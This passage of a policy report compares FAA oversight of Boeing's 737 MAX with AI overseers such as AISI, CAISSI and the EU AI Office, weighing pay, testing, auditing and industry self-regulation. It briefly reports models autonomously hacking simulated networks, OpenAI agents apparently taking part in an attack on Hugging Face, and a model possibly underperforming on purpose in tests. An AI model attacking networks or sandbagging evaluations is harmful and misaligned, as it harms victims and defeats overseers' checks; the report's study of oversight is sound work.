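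Congress authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, human-factors experts and other specialists. At $200,000 each, including benefits, this would pay for about 135 people. That would be a large addition to an office with 24 engineers, but the money was for the FAA's oversight of all manufacturers, and Congress still had to appropriate it.

### The 2024 panel and the door plug

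After the act passed, whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA oversight offices were still understaffed and that undue pressure remained a risk. The whistleblowers included a former FAA engineer and a former engineer at an engine maker, so the complaints were not only about Boeing.

The act also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel's 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, manufacturers and universities. Between February 2023 and February 2024, they reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. They found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganizing the management of its certification unit, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The designees therefore still depended on Boeing, despite the law against interference.

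The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA agreed with them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). That agreement does not show whether engineers now feel safe contradicting their managers, which will take longer to find out.

In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to allow a repair, and it was reinstalled without the four bolts that should have held it in place. The accident investigation board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff, and criticized the FAA's inspections and audits.

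The accident is a poor test of the act's limits on delegation, because the fault lay in one aircraft's assembly and not in a design finding. It does show that direct FAA control can miss assembly faults. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, instead of letting Boeing do it. The certificate confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, but an inspector at the end of production can't easily see whether there are bolts behind a wall panel.

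### Boeing's authority in 2026

The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. Boeing kept its wider authority to make certification findings, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years.

From September 29, 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the two alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the FAA's findings on production quality were comparable in its own weeks and Boeing's. It let Boeing issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026).

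Having the FAA and Boeing's staff take turns was a sensible trial because both examined similar aircraft from the same factories, so the results should have shown if Boeing's staff were much more lenient. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing results, and may have been more careful than they will be in a few years. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a fault that both groups missed. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time watching critical stages of assembly, where they might notice a missing bolt before another part hides it.

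The FAA has kept more of the design review for newer versions of the MAX. On August 3, 2026, it approved the smallest, the MAX 7, after almost a decade of review. According to the FAA (2026), its staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, and required changes to the flight-control software and pilots' warnings. Closer review explains only part of the delay, because Boeing also had to redesign an anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet.

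The FAA approved the largest version, the MAX 10, on October 20. It has also raised the monthly production limit it imposed after the door-plug accident from 38 MAX aircraft to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). In late November, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

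The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One concerns procedures for the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will operate an aircraft. The other is for the FAA to update its rule on changes to existing aircraft, under which Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of a 1960s design.

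## Which of these remedies do AI overseers already use?

AI overseers are much younger than the FAA. Britain and the United States set up theirs in 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024. They deal mainly with frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and researches their risks. It belongs to a government department and is not a regulator.
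- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) does similar work inside the US Commerce Department. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's name was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and CAISI until 2026.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Between them, these overseers already use special pay, in-house testing and borrowed experts. All three overseers rely on public money rather than user fees, and governments have only begun to delegate review to outsiders.

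### Pay and hiring

The AI Security Institute adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. Its job notice, *Expression of Interest*, lists five levels of pay.

| Level | Civil service base | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
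| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance is nearly as large as the base salary. Staff receive it as normal pay, but it doesn't count towards their pensions. AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at level 7. The same percentage of the whole salary would be about £42,000.

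AISI also needed permission to hire quickly. British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can allow exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached the regulator in 2024. The people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

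AISI and the commission agreed on "class approvals". These let AISI hire a small number of people for an agreed type of role without open competition, as long as each candidate passes technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports on how it uses the approvals, and the commission publishes exceptions for senior posts. The commission later raised AISI's allowance of exceptions and offered the same approach to other organisations. This is the commission's own account of its pilot, so it is unsurprisingly positive. Exceptions give departments specialist skills only for a fixed period, so AISI may have to keep replacing people hired this way.

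The AI Office has less freedom in hiring than AISI. Its 2025 job notices offered $55,000 to $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its recruits must be EU citizens, while AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work. Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates take other jobs in the meantime.

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives the best comparison of federal pay with pay at AI companies. It reports that new PhDs at these companies frequently receive twice the cap on ordinary US federal pay, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The cap was $195,200 in 2025, so these multiples come to about $390,000 and nearly $1 million. FAS wanted a new laboratory outside the civil service pay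 rules, so it had a reason to stress the gap.

At about $1.35 to the pound, AISI's top package is worth $196,000, almost the same as the ordinary American pay cap. The allowance closes about a third of the gap between the level 7 base and a new PhD's pay in industry, and about a ninth of the gap with a senior researcher's. The gaps may be smaller than this suggests, because London salaries are probably lower than American ones. By comparison, the SEC's special pay scale closes about three-quarters of its estimated gap at the top.

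AISI has recruited well anyway. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, including people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It offers staff early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and freedom to publish. Keeping senior people may be harder. Transformer described Geoffrey Irving, who had left DeepMind, as one of AISI's top hires. Its *Careers* page now lists him as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director.

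AI overseers also recruit from one another. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, and one of the first members of the AI Office's safety unit had come from AISI. GAO found little such movement among US financial regulators, which had to keep their pay comparable, whereas no such rule applies between AISI and the AI Office.

### Two government laboratories

CAISSI's regular budget is $10 million a year, but it had about $15 million to spend in 2026. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives the lower figure, which is what Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives the higher one because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

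| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | About 250, including 90 technical (August 2025) | Small teams, none of them hiring (September 2026) |
| Who can join | Almost any nationality, for technical jobs | US citizens |
| Access to unreleased models | Several developers provide it | Developers provide it voluntarily |
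| Recent output | Published results in December 2026 | Stopped publishing in 2026 |

The figure for AISI comes from the Associated Press's estimate that CAISI gets about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. The administration asked Congress to give CAISI $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP thinks $26 million would pay for a minimal version of the centre, and that doing everything in the administration's AI plan would cost at least $84 million.

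IFP also supports a bill to create a non-profit foundation that could raise money from companies and philanthropies for CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Company contributions would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked CAISI's findings could stop giving, whereas banks must pay the OCC's assessments.

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. An order Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers don't have to take part, Newsday reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

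The US government has blunter powers outside CAISI. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

### What AISI found in December 2026

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

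The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Neither Astra model had human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

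Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model that could break in only three times out of four would have about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The tests therefore measure what the models are capable of, not whether a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company.

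Even with those limits, an overseer could not get this kind of finding from a developer's report. AISI chose the target, ran the attacks and compared three models on the same network. The result was also useful to network defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

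AISI now needs a harder test than its Zero Energy range, because GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score and the range cannot show whether the next model is better. AISI built the range after April, and models had beaten it by the start of December. IFP's estimate for CAISSI assumes that engineers can build most tests at the start and use them for many years before major updates. That looks far too optimistic, at least for hacking tests, and an American laboratory that wanted to keep up might need more than $84 million a year.

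### CAISSI's year without a permanent leader

CAISI got a new director in April 2026, but he was out within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has also been its acting director.

The centre also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. CAISI may still be testing models and briefing officials in private, but outsiders cannot check its methods or reuse them the way other regulators and drug companies reused the FDA's tests for nitrosamines.

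In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Formally, CAISSI still reports directly to NIST's director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on September 30.

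Some critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. An overseer can lose its independence to politicians as well as to companies, and CAISI has no permanent director to resist pressure and no published results that would show whether it had given in.

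### Borrowed experts

AISI takes some people on secondment. Its job notices mention secondees only to note that their benefits may differ, and do not identify the organisations that lend them. The lender matters because a university has little to gain from a lenient test of GPT-6.2 Astra, while OpenAI or one of its competitors would gain from knowing how AISI designs its tests.

CAISSI has fewer options because the main US law on borrowing staff excludes companies. IFP suggests borrowing people from universities and other agencies, but only as a stopgap. CAISSI's Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in real use, also takes part in a National Academies research fellowship scheme.

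The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support its supervision. The panel first met shortly before the office's new powers took effect in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It resembles the EMA's outside experts more than the EMA's national assessors, because it only advises the officials who do the supervision.

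The panel will therefore be most useful if the office has enough specialists of its own to ask good questions and act on the answers. In 2026 the Commission told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In 2025 the office had more than 125 people and planned to add 35 by the end of that year, so it seems to have missed that target.

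In the summer of 2026 the Commission was again advertising contract jobs in the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which had 71 staff between them. It expects about 40 more posts to open during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200.

By the summer of 2026, the office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser. Applications for a lead scientific adviser had closed in December 2024, but the office was still looking for one in autumn 2025.

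On paper, the AI Office is the most powerful of the three overseers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers and, where necessary, access to their models. Fines for most breaches of the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. AISI has more technical staff and more experience testing models, but it cannot impose fines.

### A FINRA for AI

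In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving much of the testing to a new industry-funded body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that polices US brokers under the SEC's supervision.

Hassabis's proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* combines delegation with something close to a user fee. Companies would provide most of the funding for an oversight body, so that it could afford top specialists and large amounts of computing. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

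At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have the final say, through a federal agency like the FAA that would have the power from its first day to block a release.

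The White House considered a version of Hassabis's plan that July. The SEC would have overseen the new body, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). But a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed it, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

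The three companies then went ahead without the government. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISSI, which some of them thought had too few resources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the new authority's enforcement powers were also undecided.

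In October the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that one of its leaders, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation. But the force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it would struggle to make an unwilling developer join one. On December 2, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described a FINRA for AI as one of several ideas under discussion.

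Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want Congress to create a new expert agency, object that the companies have copied only part of FINRA's model. FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, and the SEC oversees and approves its work. A standards authority with no law or agency behind it would lack both that legal power and that oversight. The pressure group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's help.

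Competitors worry that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would help define what models need testing, could write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hassabis's plan would partly answer this complaint by exempting models below the frontier, but the exemption would not help a company like Cohere if it caught up.

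The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding with the way companies paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis. It also points out that a body with early access to every developer's models would be an obvious target for spies, and FINRA has never had to protect anything like that.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials. Each developer writes its own framework, and officials can compare it with the incidents reported, which is a light version of the checks that supervisors make on banks' internal models.

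Two newer laws would bring in outside reviewers. Illinois will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Under SB 813, California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. Neither system was operating on December 2, 2026, when Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote that both would start soon.

Unlike Boeing's designees, an auditor does not depend on the developer's managers for promotion. But a developer that hires her firm may be able to replace it with a more agreeable one next time. California's approach could limit this by letting the state remove a lax organisation from its list, though state officials would then need enough expertise to recognise a lax audit.

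AI overseers may be tempted to rely on someone else's list of good auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards authority that would accredit auditors. If a state accepted that accreditation, the developers would be helping to choose who checks them.

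## Which remedies would work for frontier AI, and under what conditions?

Most proposals for overseeing frontier AI developers borrow from older industries. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) says researchers have mostly picked those industries by intuition. To find better comparisons, the paper scored US federal agencies on five measures that seemed relevant to AI, such as the share of staff with doctorates and the fines imposed on large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency came first by a wide margin, followed by the Federal Reserve. The SEC, the OCC, the FDA and the FAA were all in the top 5%.

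Banking, medicines and aviation are therefore reasonable places to look for remedies. But the scores measure how closely an agency's work resembles AI regulation, not how well the agency does that work. They are also crude, since the FDA's highest-scoring rule is about food labelling.

### Which tests should public bodies run?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Public vs Private Bodies* who should audit AI developers, counting tests of models as audits. They compared nine auditing systems in fast-changing industries that governments class as critical infrastructure. The nine cover airliners, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The platform rules are European and the rest are American.

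The method has three steps. Officials first work out how critical an audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to check the firm's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They then consider how many audits they need, and who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do them. Finally, they choose the auditor. A critical audit should go to a public body or to specialists it appoints. A firm should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

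For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most sensitive tests, especially "white-box" tests, in which specialists examine a model's internal workings. Criminals could use the results to misuse the model. These tests are also expensive and have few agreed methods, so an outsider would struggle to tell a careful private test from a careless one. Stein and colleagues would leave simple "black-box" tests, which look only at a model's answers, to private firms under public oversight, along with audits of a developer's management and most of its security.

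By one estimate, a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff. The estimate scales the number of staff doing similar work in other sectors to the American AI industry, whose revenue is put at $25 billion a year. Scaling from the FAA's 1,800 people gives 600 to 900, and scaling from the 1,200 who work on medical devices gives 100 to 200. But scaling from about 40 people in nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000. Revenue looks like a poor guide to staffing, both because this range is so wide and because a developer that doubles its sales doesn't need twice as many people to test its models.

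A more direct calculation gives a similar answer. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. Covering four threats at five developers at once would therefore take up to 240 people. Britain's AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025.

The study describes who audits what in nine systems but does not measure whether any of them works. It also treats aviation as having heavy public involvement at every stage, although the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification by 2016. The case for public testing of dangerous abilities still holds, because it depends mostly on secrecy and independence rather than on how other industries divide the work.

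### Supervision on the banking model

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes giving officials the powers that bank supervisors have. A developer could use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model only if it accepted supervision. Officials could read its internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level. At first they would mainly collect reports and spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

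This would suit a technology that changes faster than legislators can write rules. Supervisors would also see models that developers use only internally, which a test before public release would miss. The plan is affordable because there are few developers. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Teams of that size at six AI developers would total 90 to 120 people.

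Wills acknowledges that officials with this much discretion could act arbitrarily, or defer to firms that might later offer them much higher salaries. Access and discretion are also of little use unless someone notices what matters and acts on it. In the London Whale case, the OCC already had the warning signs in JPMorgan's reports, but nobody followed them up.

The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three demanding conditions for using supervision: no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve the goal. The third condition depends heavily on whom the overseer can hire. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract people whom a government salary would not.

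### An FDA for AI

Under approval regulation, a developer could not release a model until an agency had reviewed the evidence and approved the release. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for considering this approach seriously, but not for adopting it immediately. It lists three urgent preparations and four more that governments should seriously pursue before they apply approval regulation to frontier models.

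Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in 2024 about copying the FDA. A drug is a fixed substance that a company tests against a named disease. An AI model is harder to define as a product when its developer keeps updating it and customers connect it to new tools. Nobody can list all the ways a model might cause harm, and the harm may reach people who never used it. Carpenter and Ezell thought governments should first learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests.

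The FDA's history is a reason not to wait too long, though. In 1938, before randomised trials were common in medicine, Congress required companies to show the agency that new drugs were safe. Because the FDA could demand evidence, companies had a reason to produce better evidence. An AI agency might have the same effect, but if its early tests were poor, it could also approve dangerous models and give people false reassurance.

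### Private regulators and auditors

Jack Clark, who now works at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would set a target outcome and license private regulators that could achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but one that missed the target could lose its licence.

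*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) applies this to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A licensed testing company would have to provide "high confidence" that the best available attacks could not make a model help terrorists produce biological toxins. A government panel of experts would decide what counted as high confidence and raise the standard as methods improved. Hadfield and Clark think private firms would invent better tests than public engineers would, because public engineers lack the incentives and support to innovate. But AISI, a public body, built its hardest cyber range and used it to show a large difference between OpenAI's models, which suggests that public engineers can also build useful tests.

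Clark and Hadfield recognise that the small number of developers is a serious problem for this plan. They cite an international scheme for auditing medical device makers as a promising precedent, but by August 2018 that scheme had 14 auditing organisations for 2,711 manufacturers, or nearly 200 each. If six AI developers were split evenly among three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients and could lose half its income by failing one client's model.

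After errors damaged its reputation, the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors, according to research that Clark and Hadfield cite. Harsh penalties for missing a danger might prevent similar leniency among AI regulators, but *Both eyes open* (2023), which mathematically models a market of regulators, warns that they could also discourage regulators from joining. In many of its scenarios, good regulators might not break even without government support.

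A government would also need enough expertise to tell whether the private regulators were succeeding. That is easier for self-driving cars, where it can count crashes, than for biological weapons, where there may be no attacks to count.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes voluntary certification. Developers that met a private body's standards would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. But developers that expected to fail could stay out, and people harmed by misuse of a certified developer's models would find it harder to sue. The scheme would work only if certification protected the public better than the lawsuits it replaced.

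*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their security, their decision-making and the models they use internally. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, and auditors at that level would see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

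This means auditors could make the kind of mistake the FAA made with the 737 MAX, when Boeing's safety assessment described an early version of MCAS. To reduce the risk, Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from careless audit firms. These rules would help, but the developer would usually still pay for the audit, and they call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in seeing the audit market grow.

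### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

All these proposals combine remedies that other overseers have tried. Each remedy depends on a condition that was easier to meet in some sectors than in others.

| Remedy | Condition | Does frontier AI meet it now? | Basis of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay scale | A pay gap that public money can narrow | Partly: for new PhDs, but not for senior researchers | Evidence on pay, analogy on its effects |
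| User fee | Several payers and protected public funding | No, though a law could protect the funding | Analogy |
| Secondment | Lenders with little to gain, and permanent staff who can learn | Partly, if universities lend the people | Analogy |
| Backtesting | Frequent outcomes to compare with forecasts | Only for common failures | Evidence on reporting, analogy on its use |
| In-house laboratory | Access to models, and computing power | Mostly, but often with the developer's permission | Evidence |
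| Assessor network | Several skilled national bodies | No | Evidence on staffing, analogy on results |
| Delegation | Settled standards, and an overseer able to catch errors | Not for dangerous abilities, but closer for management and security | Evidence on standards, analogy on safety |

A government could afford to pay more. Paying 100 people what new PhDs often earn at AI companies, about twice the ordinary federal cap, would cost about $20 million a year more than paying them at the cap. The bigger obstacle is the legal limit on salaries. The FDA's most generous exemption stops at the President's salary of $400,000, which is enough for a new PhD but less than half of what many senior researchers earn. AISI has recruited well while paying much less than industry, so money is not the only attraction. Nobody has shown how much better an AI oversight body would do if it paid more.

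User fees would also be affordable, but they would come from very few companies. Stein and colleagues assume a market in which two developers have a quarter of sales each and four have an eighth each. If fees were proportional to sales, the two largest would supply half the money. They could not refuse a compulsory fee, but they would have a strong bargaining position whenever the law came up for renewal. An AI law could copy the FDA's guaranteed minimum of public funding and charge a fixed price for each test, whatever the result, but the fees would still come from very few companies.

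Secondments are risky for a similar reason, because a developer would be lending its expert to the body that oversees its few direct competitors. Universities would have less to gain from lending experts, though their researchers may soon leave for industry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, shows how small the pool of experts is. By the time it came out, one contributor had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's emergency services office.

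Backtesting works for a trading desk because a supervisor gets about 250 results a year. Suppose a developer forecasts that a model has less than a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. An overseer would need about 300 years of use without a catastrophe to support that forecast with 95% confidence. Even with ten similar models in use, this would take 30 years, and the models would be obsolete well before then.

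Smaller failures happen often enough to check a developer's predictions against. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on incident reporting for frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. An overseer could compare these reports with the predictions in a developer's safety framework. It could also ask the developer to predict how its next model will score on the overseer's own tests, then run them. A developer that repeatedly underestimated its models would deserve closer attention, just as a bank does when its losses keep exceeding its VaR. This method is adapted from banking and would need a trial in AI.

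The evidence is strongest for in-house laboratories, because AISI has already produced findings that developers' customers and network defenders can use. Access to models is less secure, because although the EU can now demand it by law, AISI and its American counterpart still depend on developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can heavily influence when outsiders test a model, what they examine and what they publish.

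Outside testers can also come to depend on developers for computing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in which OpenAI's agents took part. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. That sum is about 0.5% of AISI's yearly budget but 4% of the regular yearly budget of its American counterpart. A public laboratory that plans to investigate developers should have its own budget for computing.

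A network like the EMA's would need several national bodies that could each lead an assessment. AISI has by far the largest known technical staff of the three main overseers, so a network today would consist mostly of AISI and bodies that relied on its work. The EU's panel of 60 experts could advise such a network but would not give it a second laboratory. Governments may also be reluctant to share results that reveal new ways to attack computers, a problem the EMA rarely has with medicines.

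Delegation is least suited to judging dangerous abilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. A designee for an AI model would often have to invent the rule as well as apply it, whereas a designee for an aircraft wing can check it against an existing rule for how much load it must bear.

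Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggest starting with broad principles and making them more specific as safety practices mature. They also want officials to watch closely how developers apply the principles. That is sensible, but judging whether a developer has met a broad principle takes more expertise than checking a detailed rule, and Schuett and colleagues assume regulators have little. They therefore call for urgently building up regulators' capacity.

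Some legislators are acting before the standards are ready. California's governor has signed laws creating a system of independent verifiers and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The state has until January 1, 2028 to certify the verifiers. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a bill requiring independent tests of the most capable models, but in early December it was still stuck in talks with the House (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). Certification will be of little use unless the states can recognise a bad test.

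### Checking a claim about cyberattacks

Suppose a developer tells an overseer that its new model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. The overseer first has to make the claim precise. "Cannot" may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that its safeguards stop customers from getting that help. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards. "Serious help" also needs a threshold, such as enabling a novice to break into a defended company network.

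**Testing by the overseer.** The overseer's staff switch off the safeguards, give the model good hacking tools and let it attack a simulated network. If it breaks in, they have disproved the claim that it lacks the skill, at least for networks like that one. If it fails all 12 times they try, they have learned much less, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in five would still fail 12 in a row about 7% of the time. They would need 299 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate on that network was below 1%. Those runs would cost about $15,000 at $50 each, the cost of AISI's fastest successful run.

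More runs would not help if the tools were poor or the model was deliberately underperforming. The staff should also try different tools, train the model further, and compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. They should repeat the main tests with the safeguards on. AISI has exposed dangerous abilities with this approach, but there is no comparable evidence that it can prove a model safe.

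**A second team.** Another institute could test the model without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the model has a dangerous ability, and there is a one-in-ten chance that no current method can reveal it. Otherwise, each team has a one-in-five chance of missing it. One team would miss the ability 28% of the time, and two teams would both miss it about 14% of the time. A third team would reduce this only to about 11%, because it would be limited by the same methods. The money for a third team would be better spent on developing new ones.

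The numbers are invented, and the case for a second team rests on an analogy with the EMA. The teams should at least use different tools and design their own attacks. If both run the same benchmark, the second team will mostly catch clerical errors.

**The developer's designees.** The overseer could instead authorise some of the developer's own engineers to make the finding. They know the model best and can examine its internal workings, so they may find abilities that outsiders miss. But their employer wants to release the model, and some of them may own shares in the company. They may also share their colleagues' view of what a realistic attack looks like.

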